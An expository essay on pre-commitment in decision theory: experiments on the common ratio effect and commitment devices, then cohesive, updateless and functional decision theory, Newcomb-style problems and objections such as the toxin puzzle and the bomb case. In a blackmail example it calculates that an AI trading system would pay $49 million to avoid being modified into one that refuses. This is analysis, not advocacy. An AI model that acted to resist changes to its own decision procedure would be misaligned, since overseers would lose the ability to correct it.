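Experiments on planning often start from the common ratio effect. Many people prefer a sure 10 to an 80% chance of 16, but prefer a 20% chance of 16 to a 25% chance of 10. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, which doesn't change an expected-utility maximiser's preference. An experimenter can turn the second pair into a decision tree in which subjects have a 75% chance of getting nothing and otherwise face a choice between the sure 10 and the 80% chance of 16. Subjects can choose after they survive the first draw or commit to a choice before it.

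Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested four principles that together would rule out the effect. They found that people violated timing independence, the principle that it makes no difference whether people choose before or after the first draw. They also paid real money without building any of the principles into the design. This is difficult because the usual method of giving each subject many tasks and paying for one at random turns the whole session into a decision tree, and relies on subjects treating each task as if it were the only one.

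Violations of timing independence show that plans and later choices can differ, but not how a given person deals with the difference. In *Dynamic decision making. What do people do?*, Hey and Panaccione (2011) tried to classify individuals as resolute, sophisticated, naive or myopic. Their subjects made two decisions about how to allocate a sum of money, with a random event in between. The majority came out as resolute, a smaller but significant group as sophisticated, and few as either of the other types.

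This result counts against the assumption, common in work on equilibrium strategies, that people will abandon a plan once it stops looking best. But a plan is probably easier to stick to in a short laboratory task than when it means resisting a drug or saving for years. The classification also works only for people whose preferences would change along the way, because a consistent expected-utility maximiser makes the same choices whether she is naive, sophisticated or resolute.

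People might also keep to a plan because they think that risks already past still count, as Machina argued they may. *Are bygones bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2005) describes an experiment testing whether choices depend on earlier events or on possibilities that can no longer occur. It compared separate groups under three treatments, and the version published in 2012 reported no evidence that choices depend on either. If that holds more widely, few people choose as Machina's mother does when only money is at stake.

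A difference between plan and choice need not come from weak resolve either. *When Allais meets Ulysses* gave the same subjects several versions of the common ratio problem and tested whether they treat a two-stage gamble like the equivalent one-stage gamble. Violations depended strongly on the size of the probabilities. Someone who chooses differently before and after a draw may value the two-stage gamble differently from its one-stage equivalent.

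### Do people want to be bound?

Outside the laboratory, researchers can offer people a restriction and see who accepts it. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines. The bank then offered a randomly chosen 710 of them an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so in the terms of menu choice it was an ordinary account with some options removed. Of those offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open one. After a year, the average balance of the group offered the account, including those who declined it, had grown by 81 percentage points more than that of the control group.

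In other studies, usually between 10% and 30% of people accept a commitment contract when offered one. Some of them may accept by mistake, so these figures may not equal the share of people who foresee a problem with self-control. If nobody wanted a contract and 30% of people answered at random, 15% would still accept one.

Carrera and co-authors (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, looked for such errors among 1,248 gym members. They offered contracts that paid only if the member went often enough, and others that paid only if the member stayed away often enough. Neither kind had a financial advantage over the same payment without conditions. Someone who struggles to exercise might want the contract for more visits, but has no reason to want the one for fewer. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. Information that made members more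 aware of their inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts, although a simple theory of sophistication would predict an increase.

This is strong evidence that acceptance alone is a poor measure of foresight, at least for contracts of this kind. But it doesn't show that all demand is noise. The contracts for more visits did increase exercise, and random answers can't easily explain why impatient women in the Philippines were more likely to open the account.

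People may also want a commitment and misjudge whether they can keep it. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2020) found that 55% of low-income savers in the Philippines who took up a commitment savings product defaulted and lost money. Many of them knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it. *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (Derksen et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in a trial of HIV testing in Malawi, where a substantial share of those who put down a deposit as a commitment lost it.

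### Choices that fit more than one explanation

Some people want to restrict their options even though they expect to resist temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer's model allows for this because resisting takes effort, but in Strotz's model someone who expects to keep to her plan gains nothing by binding herself. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) tested for such people. Subjects ranked menus with and without access to a story that they might be tempted to read during a tedious task. A random device then decided which menu each subject got, so some who had asked for the restriction faced the temptation anyway. Between a quarter and a third of subjects ranked the menus like people who expect to resist with effort, and nearly all of them did resist when they had access to the story.

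Gul and Pesendorfer note that for people who expect to give in, their model without self-control has the same implications for behaviour as Strotz's. In Strotz's account, the woman at lunch has come to prefer the hamburger, so removing it helps her morning self but harms her lunchtime self. In Gul and Pesendorfer's account, her preferences never changed, and removing the hamburger simply makes her better off.

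An investor who takes the 10 after heads may likewise be resolute, or she may share Machina's view of past risks. She would also take it if she had never made a plan but was doing what she would have planned.

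## Can "do what you would have committed to" be stated as an exact rule?

Under the general pre-commitment rule, an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do. For an investor who never made a plan, the rule doesn't specify when she would have chosen one, what she would have believed and wanted at the time, or which plans she could have picked. Several theories fill these gaps with different formulas.

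### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham defines a decision problem as the agent's credences, utilities and available acts at a choice point. A comprehensive strategy is a policy that assigns an act to every decision problem, so it must prescribe the same act at any two choice points where all three are the same. For example, someone who has forgotten how a coin landed can't follow a strategy of betting on heads only if it landed heads.

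To represent binding, Meacham adds to every choice point of a decision tree one binding act for each comprehensive strategy, and he calls the enlarged tree the binding closure of the original. Cohesive decision theory is for agents who are still in the original tree, and it requires the acts that they would have bound themselves to at the start. It ranks strategies by their cohesive expected utility:

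CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

This formula gives the ex ante expected utility of strategy S as a policy, calculated from the agent's initial credences ic and initial utilities iu, although "initial credences" can mean more than one thing. The agent should find a strategy with the highest CoEU and perform the act it assigns to the present decision problem.

The colon in ic(w : S) is again a placeholder. In the evidential form of the theory, ic(w : S) is the agent's initial credence in w conditional on its following S. In the causal form, it is the initial credence in w "imaged" on S. Imaging moves the credence in each world where the agent doesn't follow S to the most similar world where the agent does, keeping fixed whatever S could not influence. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made her prediction before the agent existed, the evidential form recommends taking one box and the causal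 form recommends taking both.

The evidential form also can't evaluate a strategy S if the agent was certain from the start that it would not follow S, because its credences conditional on following S are then undefined. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) raise this problem for EDT, under which an agent that knows which act it will perform can't compare that act with any other.

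An agent that ranks strategies by its initial credences can still use what it has learned since, because the strategy takes its current credences as an input. For the woman with the umbrella, the best policy has one instruction for a high credence in rain and another for a low one. The forecast at breakfast determines which instruction applies, but it doesn't make her rank the policies again. Similarly, an agent that pays in counterfactual mugging knows that the coin landed tails.

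Meacham also gives a version that uses only the agent's present state of mind:

CoEU₂(S) = Σ cr(icᵢ) × Σ icᵢ(w : S) × u(w)

The agent may be unsure what its initial credences were, so it averages over the possibilities icᵢ, weighting each by its current credence cr. The utilities u are its current ones. The two formulas agree for an agent who knows its initial credences and whose values have never changed. They disagree for someone who initially cared about the happiness of all sentient beings and now cares only about money. She should go on promoting happiness under the first formula and pursue money under the second. Both are reasonable readings of "do what you would have bound yourself to do".

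### Updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes a later version, UDT1.1, as an exact procedure. The algorithm considers every function f that assigns an output to each possible input, and calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the algorithm implements f. It does this before it receives any input. If f* is the function with the highest value, the algorithm responds to an input X by returning f*(X). As in cohesive decision theory, what the agent observes selects an instruction from a policy that it ranked without that observation.

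Dai's first version ranked single outputs. In a passage quoted in *UDT1.01*, he says he had assumed that these separate choices would produce the best overall strategy, but then found an apparent counterexample in which instances of the algorithm fail to coordinate.

Dai called M the algorithm's "mathematical intuition" but, as McAllister points out, did not explain precisely how it works. The procedure is therefore exact only once someone supplies M, which determines what a predictor would do if the agent had a different policy.

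Yudkowsky and Soares take up this question in functional decision theory (FDT). They imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe that perform the same calculation. Neither affects the other, but if the sum had a different answer, both would display it. They call this relation between the two displays subjunctive dependence. The calculators' colours are not related in this way, so if both were pink, repainting one would not change the other. A predictor who works out what an agent's decision function will return is like the second calculator, so under FDT the agent treats the prediction as depending on its decision.

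In their formula, an agent with probabilities P, a graph G of what depends on what, and an observation x should choose

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

V is the utility of the outcome. The operator "do", from Judea Pearl's work on causal models, sets a variable to a chosen value and updates only the variables that depend on it. A CDT agent conditions on its input x and then applies the operator to its physical act. An FDT agent doesn't condition on x, and applies the operator to the output of its decision function for that input.

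The published formula ranks acts separately for each observation. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version that ranks whole policies, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents.

| Theory | What the agent ranks | Beliefs behind the ranking | How it evaluates an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesive decision theory | Comprehensive strategies | Initial credences | By conditioning or by imaging |
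| UDT1.1 | Functions from inputs to outputs | Beliefs before any input | By the function M, left open |
| FDT, as published | Acts, given an observation | P, not conditioned on that observation | By changing the function's output and following the graph G |

FDT can require an agent to suppose something logically impossible. If a decision function returns "one box" for some input, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent must suppose that the function returns something it can't return. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims that may turn out to be contradictory, and that an agent only needs to handle limited questions about its own predictors. But they don't define how this reasoning works, and instead require the graph G as an input. They say that working out such a graph from observation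 is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Wolfgang Schwarz also notes that spelling out FDT requires a way to compute probabilities under the supposition that FDT recommends a given act.

### Using proofs instead of a graph

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that needs no graph and treats both the agent and its environment as programs. The procedure lists the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it goes through the policies in a fixed order. It returns the first policy for which standard arithmetic proves that if the agent's program returns this policy, the environment's program returns this outcome. If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it returns the first policy on the list.

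The test case is a wealthy AI system that trades stocks. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays her $100 million. She dislikes risk, so she releases it only if she is confident that the system will pay, which she judges from a copy of its original source code. The possible outcomes for the system, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The procedure first searches for a proof that some policy guarantees 0. It finds no such proof for "pay", because the researcher blackmails systems that pay. It finds one for "refuse", because the copy would refuse too and she would not release the virus, so it returns "refuse".

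A version of CDT that ranks whole policies still recommends paying in this case. The researcher already has the source code, so nothing the system does now causally affects how the copy behaves.

The procedure has serious limits as a general definition. No ordinary program can always determine whether a proof exists. The search also needs a proof that a policy leads to one particular outcome, so it can't handle a predictor who is right only 99% of the time.

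The procedure can even fail in simple cases. Suppose it evaluates the choices of a program that always returns "low", in a setting where "high" is worth 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return "medium". In standard logic, anything follows from a false assumption, so arithmetic also proves that if the program returns "medium", it gets 3. If the procedure tries "medium" before "high", it picks "medium" as the best policy.

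This can't happen when the procedure evaluates its own choices, as long as arithmetic is consistent. If arithmetic proved that the procedure would not choose some policy, the search would end by choosing a policy that arithmetic proves it would not choose, which is a contradiction.

### Four policies for the transparent boxes

In the transparent-box problem from *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the predictor is right 99% of the time, so the box may turn out full or empty whatever the agent's policy is. She fills it if and only if she predicts one-boxing on seeing it full. The agent has four policies:

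| Policy | Chance the box is full | Payoff if full | Payoff if empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | 0.99 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 990,010 |
| Always one-box | 0.99 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Always two-box | 0.01 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | 0.01 | 1,001,000 | 0 | 10,010 |

The best policy is to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty. Leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box earns nothing, because the prediction depends only on what the agent would do with a full one. The FDT formula gives the same policy when applied to each observation separately. For a full box, the expected value of one-boxing is at least $979,010 higher than that of two-boxing. For an empty box, two-boxing is better by $10 if the agent would one-box with a full box, and by $990 if it wouldn't.

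The words "on seeing it full" matter. Suppose the predictor only predicts whether the agent will take one box, and fills the box if so. An agent that two-boxes when the box is full and one-boxes when it is empty will make every prediction false, so no accurate predictor could exist for it. Meacham avoids this problem by not letting agents with such dispositions take the boxes. *Mechanised Causal Graphs* instead has the predictor predict the agent's response to a specific observation. That response is part of the agent's policy, which is the same whatever is in the box.

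Suppose instead that the predictor fills the box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it empty. With the same amounts and accuracy as before, the best policy is now to two-box if the box is full and one-box if it is empty, which is worth 990,990. The policy that was best in the table is worth only 10,990, the lowest of the four. So an agent looking at two full boxes can't work out which act it would have committed to without knowing which response the predictor was predicting.

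### Observations and dependence

An agent might take only the full box because it doesn't condition on seeing the million, or because it has an unusual view of what depends on its choice. Discussions of UDT and FDT often conflate these two reasons. Mechanised causal graphs help to separate them. An ordinary causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. A mechanised graph adds a node for each variable that determines how the variable responds to its inputs. For the agent's act, this node is the agent's policy.

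The agent then has two choices to make. The first is whether to rank acts after conditioning on what it has observed, or to rank policies without conditioning on it. *Mechanised Causal Graphs* calls theories of the first kind "updateful" and theories of the second kind "updateless". The second choice is what to count as depending on the decision: whatever the decision is evidence about, whatever it causes, or whatever follows from it causally or logically. Combining these choices gives six theories.

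The paper compares them on three problems: the two familiar box problems and a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
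| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the dilemma, the agent has nothing relevant to observe, so only a theory's notion of dependence affects what it recommends. With transparent boxes, the recommendation depends only on how the theory treats observations. FDT recommends one-boxing there because it is updateless, and updateless CDT does the same without appealing to logical dependence, provided the agent's policy is one of the causes of the prediction. If the predictor had finished before the agent existed, updateless CDT would recommend taking both boxes.

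An updateless agent ranks whole policies rather than acts, and does so without conditioning on what it has seen. Neither change is enough alone. If an agent ranks policies after conditioning on seeing the million, every policy that one-boxes on a full box is worth 1,000,000 and every policy that two-boxes on it is worth 1,001,000, so the agent takes both boxes. If a CDT agent ignores what it has seen but still ranks acts, it also takes both, because doing so adds 1,000 whatever the box contains.

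The kind of dependence a rule uses affects what an agent would have to find out. An EDT agent could watch similar agents in the same problem and record what they observe, what they do and how well they fare. A CDT agent could learn what it needs from an experiment that randomly assigns acts to similar agents, provided the predictor could not foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign policies instead. But nobody has described an experiment, even in principle, that would reveal what depends logically on an agent's policy.

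For this reason, *Mechanised Causal Graphs* suggests that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined.

### Can a program simply follow the rule?

A program that keeps commitments is easy to write. It stores pairs of situations and acts, and checks them whenever it has to choose. If its present situation is stored, it performs the paired act. Otherwise it calls an ordinary decision procedure such as CDT. So even if we doubt human resolve, we can build an agent that keeps a commitment without deciding again.

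But the program follows only the commitments already in its memory. Nesov's agent first hears of counterfactual mugging when Omega asks for the $100. If the agent is this program, it finds nothing about Omega in its memory, calls CDT and refuses. To follow the general pre-commitment rule, it would need to work out which commitment it would have stored, which it can't do by looking in its memory.

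UDT1.1 has a similar design, except that its memory is complete from the start. McAllister notes that once an algorithm has stored f*, it needs no further calculations of expected utility. Finding f* is the hard part, since even two possible acts in each of 20 situations give 1,048,576 policies to compare, and someone still has to supply M. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their formulas would be intractable with realistic models of the world.

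Letting the program fill its own memory doesn't give an exact rule either, because a program with the same goals, facing the same game, would store different instructions depending on when it can first write them. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT program that will face a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. If it can modify itself before the copying, it commits to cooperating, because both copies will inherit the commitment and get 2 each instead of 1. If it can only modify itself afterwards, it doesn't commit, because each copy regards the other's choice as causally independent of its own.

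A programmer can still implement the rule for a small problem like the transparent boxes by entering the table and having the program follow the best row. But the programmer must first decide what the predictor responds to and from which moment to calculate the values.

### What the rule needs before it gives an answer

An exact rule first needs a defined set of policies to choose from. Soares and Fallenstein assume that the available acts and possible observations are given, and they admit that identifying them is a problem in itself. A deterministic program does only one thing in a given situation, so it isn't obvious which other acts it "could" perform. Even a clearly defined set may have no best policy. Meacham describes an agent that will receive however many dollars it asks for, so whatever number it picks, a larger one would have been better. He allows such an agent to settle for any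 sufficiently high value, or for one extremely close to the upper limit if there is one.

The rule must also specify how predictions depend on policies. In the transparent-box problem, this includes which response the predictor considers and how accurate she is. In the blackmail case, it includes whether a copy's behaviour counts as depending on the agent's policy when the two are connected logically but not causally.

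Both of these inputs leave the standpoint open, and under CDT the standpoint also determines which predictions the agent's policy can still influence.

Finally, the rule needs a way to settle ties. If the predictor with the transparent boxes never makes a mistake, the two policies that one-box on a full box are both worth exactly 1,000,000, but they assign different acts to an empty one. Meacham's rule permits either act. The proof-based procedure returns whichever policy comes first in its list.

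### The great commitment

Some defenders of updateless reasoning think an agent can adopt the rule at once and work out these details later. The agent would do this by making the "great commitment", a resolution to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. They argue that this commitment is good by definition, so every agent should make it as soon as possible. An agent that accepts CDT can make it without changing its view of which acts are rational, because it is only deciding how to constrain its later self, which may then act irrationally.

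The great commitment has clear implications in some cases. If a blackmailer will make his threat only after predicting whether the agent would pay, every theory in the table above favours committing in advance to refuse. But two agents could make the great commitment in the same words and still act differently in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made the prediction before they existed. An agent that evaluates commitments by their causal effects will take both boxes, while one that evaluates them as evidence will take only one, and both will have kept their promise. Defenders accept that the scope of the commitment still needs research. Until that is done, anyone who makes it doesn't know everything they have promised.

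Whether the rule is trivially good to adopt also depends on when an agent adopts it. If committing to an act is good, then trivially an agent does well to commit to it, but it doesn't follow that an agent gains by committing now to everything that would have been good to commit to earlier.

In the blackmail case, a CDT system may be sure that the researcher will release the virus because her copy of its code would pay. It then expects to lose $100 million if it remains free to pay and $150 million if it commits to refusing. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the system would pay $49 million to avoid being changed into one that refuses.

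Defenders of the great commitment can reply that such cases hardly ever affect people. Almost nobody has had their behavior predicted precisely enough to show whether they already followed an updateless theory or would only later make the great commitment. If so, a person loses very little by committing late. The reply is weaker for software, because anyone with a copy of the original code can run it to see what it would do.

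## Is it rational to carry out a commitment that was never made?

Unlike an agent that has made the great commitment, the agent in Nesov's counterfactual mugging has promised nothing. Under the general pre-commitment rule, it should still pay the $100, because before the toss it would have bound itself to pay.

Parfit's hitchhiker helps to separate three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the traveller benefits from being bound to pay, because a driver who sees a binding contract will take him to town. The second is that he benefits from being disposed to pay, because the driver reads his character. The third is that it is rational for him to pay once he has arrived. A defender of CDT can advise him to sign a contract, or to become more honest while he waits by the road, and still hold that if he reaches town with neither a contract nor any scruples, he should keep his $1,000.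 The pre-commitment rule is about the act itself, so the benefits of contracts and honesty don't establish it without further argument.

### Do agents who follow the rule do better?

The most direct argument for the rule is that its followers end up richer. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the title of a 1981 paper by David Lewis. Defenders of EDT use it against CDT in Newcomb's problem, where both sides expect one-boxers to end up richer. In the version with transparent boxes, defenders of the pre-commitment rule can also use it against EDT.

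The usual reply is that a predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent, and a defender of EDT will deny that the rewarded act is irrational. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) says he was a committed two-boxer for decades but now finds the reply self-pitying.

Causal theorists have a stronger example in Gallow (2021), *Decision and Foreknowledge*. Two boxes, Lefty and Righty, always contain equal amounts. A reliable predictor put $100 in each if she foresaw that the agent would take Lefty, and $10 in each if she foresaw Righty. People who take Lefty almost always leave with more, but any given agent would get the same sum from either box. Gallow argues that the agent controls only how confident it is that the $100 is there, and mistakes this for control over the money. A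 defender of the rule can answer that the agent loses no money by taking Lefty, and that people with the policy of taking it do about $90 better. But the example shows that one group can be richer than another even though nobody in either group would have gained by choosing differently.

The argument also depends on what counts as doing better. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that an agent looking at two transparent boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both, whether the second box is full or empty. Agents that follow functional decision theory (FDT) do better only if we also count their greater chance of facing a full box. Schwarz accepts that this can matter to an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. But the engineer's best choice depends on the environment, and if someone there punishes agents for using FDT, the engineer should build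 a different kind of agent.

A related argument is that a good theory should recommend itself. The philosopher Brian Skyrms noted in 1982 that choosing a decision method is itself a decision problem. In Meacham's terms, a rule is self-recommending from a standpoint if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest from that standpoint. EDT fails this test with transparent boxes, because it ranks one-boxing above two-boxing before the agent sees the contents, but an EDT agent will two-box after seeing them. CDT fails it in Newcomb's problem from a standpoint before the predictor makes her prediction. Meacham doesn't blame a rule for failing when the agent expects to forget things, change its values or disobey the rule, but none of these explains the failures in the box problems.

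It isn't obvious that a correct decision theory must recommend itself. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, distinguishes a criterion for judging acts from a procedure for choosing them. In chess, the criterion of success is checkmate, but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early. Likewise, CDT might be the right criterion for judging acts even if it recommends training oneself to choose by a different procedure. Self-recommendation is therefore good evidence about which procedure to adopt, but weaker evidence about which acts are rational.

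### Are losses for want of binding the theory's fault?

Defenders of standard decision theory can admit that their agents lose and blame the lack of a binding device. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss puzzles that involve infinities. In one, an agent faces an endless series of choices and ends in disaster although each choice looked sensible. They conclude that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Meacham draws from this what he calls the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. If the principle is right, standard decision theory is not undermined by the case of a hitchhiker who is left in the desert because he cannot bind himself.

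Frank Arntzenius later devised a series of baseball bets in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents, and Meacham uses it to test the principle. The Yankees play the Red Sox ten times, with a 90% chance of winning each game. The agent may bet on every game, on these terms:

| Bet | If the Yankees win | If the Red Sox win | Expected value per game | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 | +$7 |
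| Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 | −$7 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. A CDT agent ignores this, because it learns nothing about what its bet could cause, and bets on the Yankees every time. If an EDT agent hears that it will win, it compares winning $2 on the Red Sox with winning $1 on the Yankees. If it hears that it will lose, it compares losing $1 on the Red Sox with losing $2 on the Yankees. Either way it bets on the Red Sox, so it can expect to lose $7 overall, while the CDT agent can expect to gain $7.

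The Binding Principle excuses this loss, because an EDT agent with a binding device would have committed itself to betting on the Yankees before hearing any prediction. It doesn't excuse CDT in Newcomb's problem if the prediction came before the agent was born, because a binding device would then be no use to a CDT agent. So the principle helps EDT more than CDT, although it was proposed to defend standard decision theory in general.

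Meacham rejects the principle because of a parallel case about randomised acts. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people very reliably, has already chosen the city where she will wait for him. Under CDT, as soon as the man decides on one city, the other looks better. This instability disappears if he can toss a coin that Death can't predict, which would also give him a 50% chance of survival. A defender of CDT might say that the instability doesn't count against the theory because it affects only people without such a coin.

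Meacham replies that a man with an unpredictable coin has more options and far better prospects, so he faces a different problem. Good advice in that problem doesn't make up for bad advice in the original one. Similarly, an agent with a binding device has options that an unbound agent lacks. The EDT agent would have been fine if it could have bound itself to bet on the Yankees, but it couldn't, and it still needed advice.

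He does accept the weaker principle that a bad result isn't a fault in any particular rule if no rule could avoid it without binding the agent. But this principle doesn't excuse EDT's loss in the baseball bets, because cohesive decision theory avoids that loss without a binding device. An agent that follows cohesive decision theory backs the Yankees in every game because the strategy that was best at the start prescribes doing so.

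Meacham's objection is convincing, but it shows only that such losses count against a theory. He allows that standard decision theory may still be the most plausible one overall. Someone who already thinks each bet on the Red Sox was rational can regard the $7 loss as a result of being rational in an unusual situation.

### Intending to drink a toxin

CDT's defenders want to say that a disposition can be rational even when the act it leads to is not. This is harder to defend if an agent can't acquire the disposition while regarding the act as irrational. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a billionaire who offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and if she passes, she will have the money by ten in the morning. She doesn't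 have to drink the toxin to keep it.

By the afternoon, she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. If she plans to change her mind after midnight, she doesn't intend to drink. The contract forbids arrangements that would bind her to drink, such as hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't, as well as hypnosis and forgetting. Kavka concludes that she can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He thinks that intentions depend on reasons for acting much as beliefs depend on evidence, so the offer of a million dollars can't produce an intention, just as it can't produce a belief.

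If he is right, a clear-headed agent can't have the most profitable disposition while believing that the act would be irrational. One response is that drinking is rational after all. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in the 1990s that an agent should carry out a plan if it expects to do better by adopting and carrying out the plan than it would have done without the plan. Winning a million and being ill for a day is better than neither, so she should drink, and for the same reason the hitchhiker should pay.

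Gauthier's test is narrower than the general pre-commitment rule. Suppose Nesov's agent did resolve to pay before the coin landed tails. Paying would leave the agent $100 worse off than if it had never adopted the plan, so by this test it should refuse. By the same test, a person should not carry out a failed threat if doing so would hurt them, and Gauthier came to think that carrying out such a threat was irrational.

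Michael Bratman, who wrote *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), values plans because they let people coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Plans can't do this if people reopen every question whenever they have to act, so it is often reasonable not to reconsider. But Bratman doesn't recommend drinking the toxin. He thinks someone should resist a temptation if she will later be glad she kept to her plan and would regret giving it up, and a person who has the million and doesn't drink the toxin will have nothing to regret that evening.

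Andreou surveys arguments of both kinds. Some defend not reconsidering, while others evaluate ways of deliberating and hold that it is rational to act on a beneficial one, even against one's present preference. She suggests that the contrast between judging acts and judging ways of deliberating may be too simple, because what someone is doing at a given moment usually extends beyond that moment. She thinks the verdicts will agree if we judge both the act and the way of deliberating as wholes, or both as they unfold. In the toxin case, judging the whole act would mean treating drinking as the last stage of earning the million. A critic will reply that by the afternoon the agent can skip that stage and lose nothing.

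Spohn thinks CDT itself can recommend drinking. If the person decides only in the afternoon, her decision affects only her health, so she shouldn't drink. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the later drinking. Deciding to drink then gets her the reward and a day's illness, and by ordinary causal reasoning the reward is worth the illness. Spohn calls such models reflexive because they include the agent's own decision among the causes.

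He also changes the familiar smoking example so that the desire to smoke causes cancer, instead of sharing a cause with it. A rational person should then avoid having the desire, and so won't smoke.

Newcomb's problem is harder for this account, since the agent usually starts to deliberate when the boxes are already in front of it. Spohn suggests that the agent may then discover that it was committed to one-boxing all along. A person might have a commitment without ever having thought about it, just as most people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa. The predictor could then have based her prediction on that commitment. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem.

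Someone could therefore have a commitment without ever having made one. But this doesn't help an agent that lacks one. If Nesov's agent was never disposed to pay, deciding to pay after the coin has landed is too late to affect what Omega would have done on heads. The account also relies on the person with the toxin not thinking again in the afternoon, because Spohn counts her as decided only if she refuses to reconsider. If she does reconsider, his model of a late decision applies, and she should not drink the toxin.

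### Do only present beliefs and aims matter?

The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that what someone ought to do now depends only on her present state of mind, so her earlier plans don't bind her. Her choices over time may leave her worse off than another series that was open to her, but each can still be rational, because she doesn't control at one time what she does at another. Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between several people. An earlier plan still matters if she remembers good reasons for it or if changing it would have disadvantages, but a plan she never made can't matter in either way.

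Meacham considers a similar complaint, that an agent should act on what seems reasonable by its current credences and not by its initial ones. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences. The second version of his theory also uses only the agent's present state of mind. So even if only present attitudes count, Hedden's side still has to show that an agent should use its present beliefs to rank its acts rather than to work out which strategy was best at the start.

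### The bomb

In MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT, the best policy can require a horrible death. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if it takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever respond to its choice.

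CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. MacAskill argues that FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too and there would be no bomb. He thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result. He thinks any plausible theory should respect this principle.

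Defenders of FDT reply that agents who would take Left almost never see a bomb. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) points out that they keep both their lives and their $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. Suppose the predictor simulated what the agent does on seeing a bomb. An agent whose policy is to take Right then loses $100 nearly every time, while an agent whose policy is to take Left burns to death in one of a trillion trillion cases. Taking Left is the better policy unless the agent considers burning to death more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. Abram Demski adds that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. He compares complaining about the bomb to complaining about a good bet after losing it.

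The comparison with gambling is weak because a gambler who has lost can't take back the bet, while an agent looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live. MacAskill can agree that taking Left was the better policy and still deny that it is now the rational act.

The case is also less clear than it looks because, as another commenter on the essay noted, MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb, so the updateless theories also recommend paying to take Right. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the real agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. A selfish agent should then take Right, since taking Left kills it if it is real and its choice makes no difference to it if it is a simulation. The discussion under the essay then came down to whether the agent had committed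 in advance. One participant said that a selfish person would have bound himself to Left before opening his eyes, and the reply was that he hadn't in fact done so.

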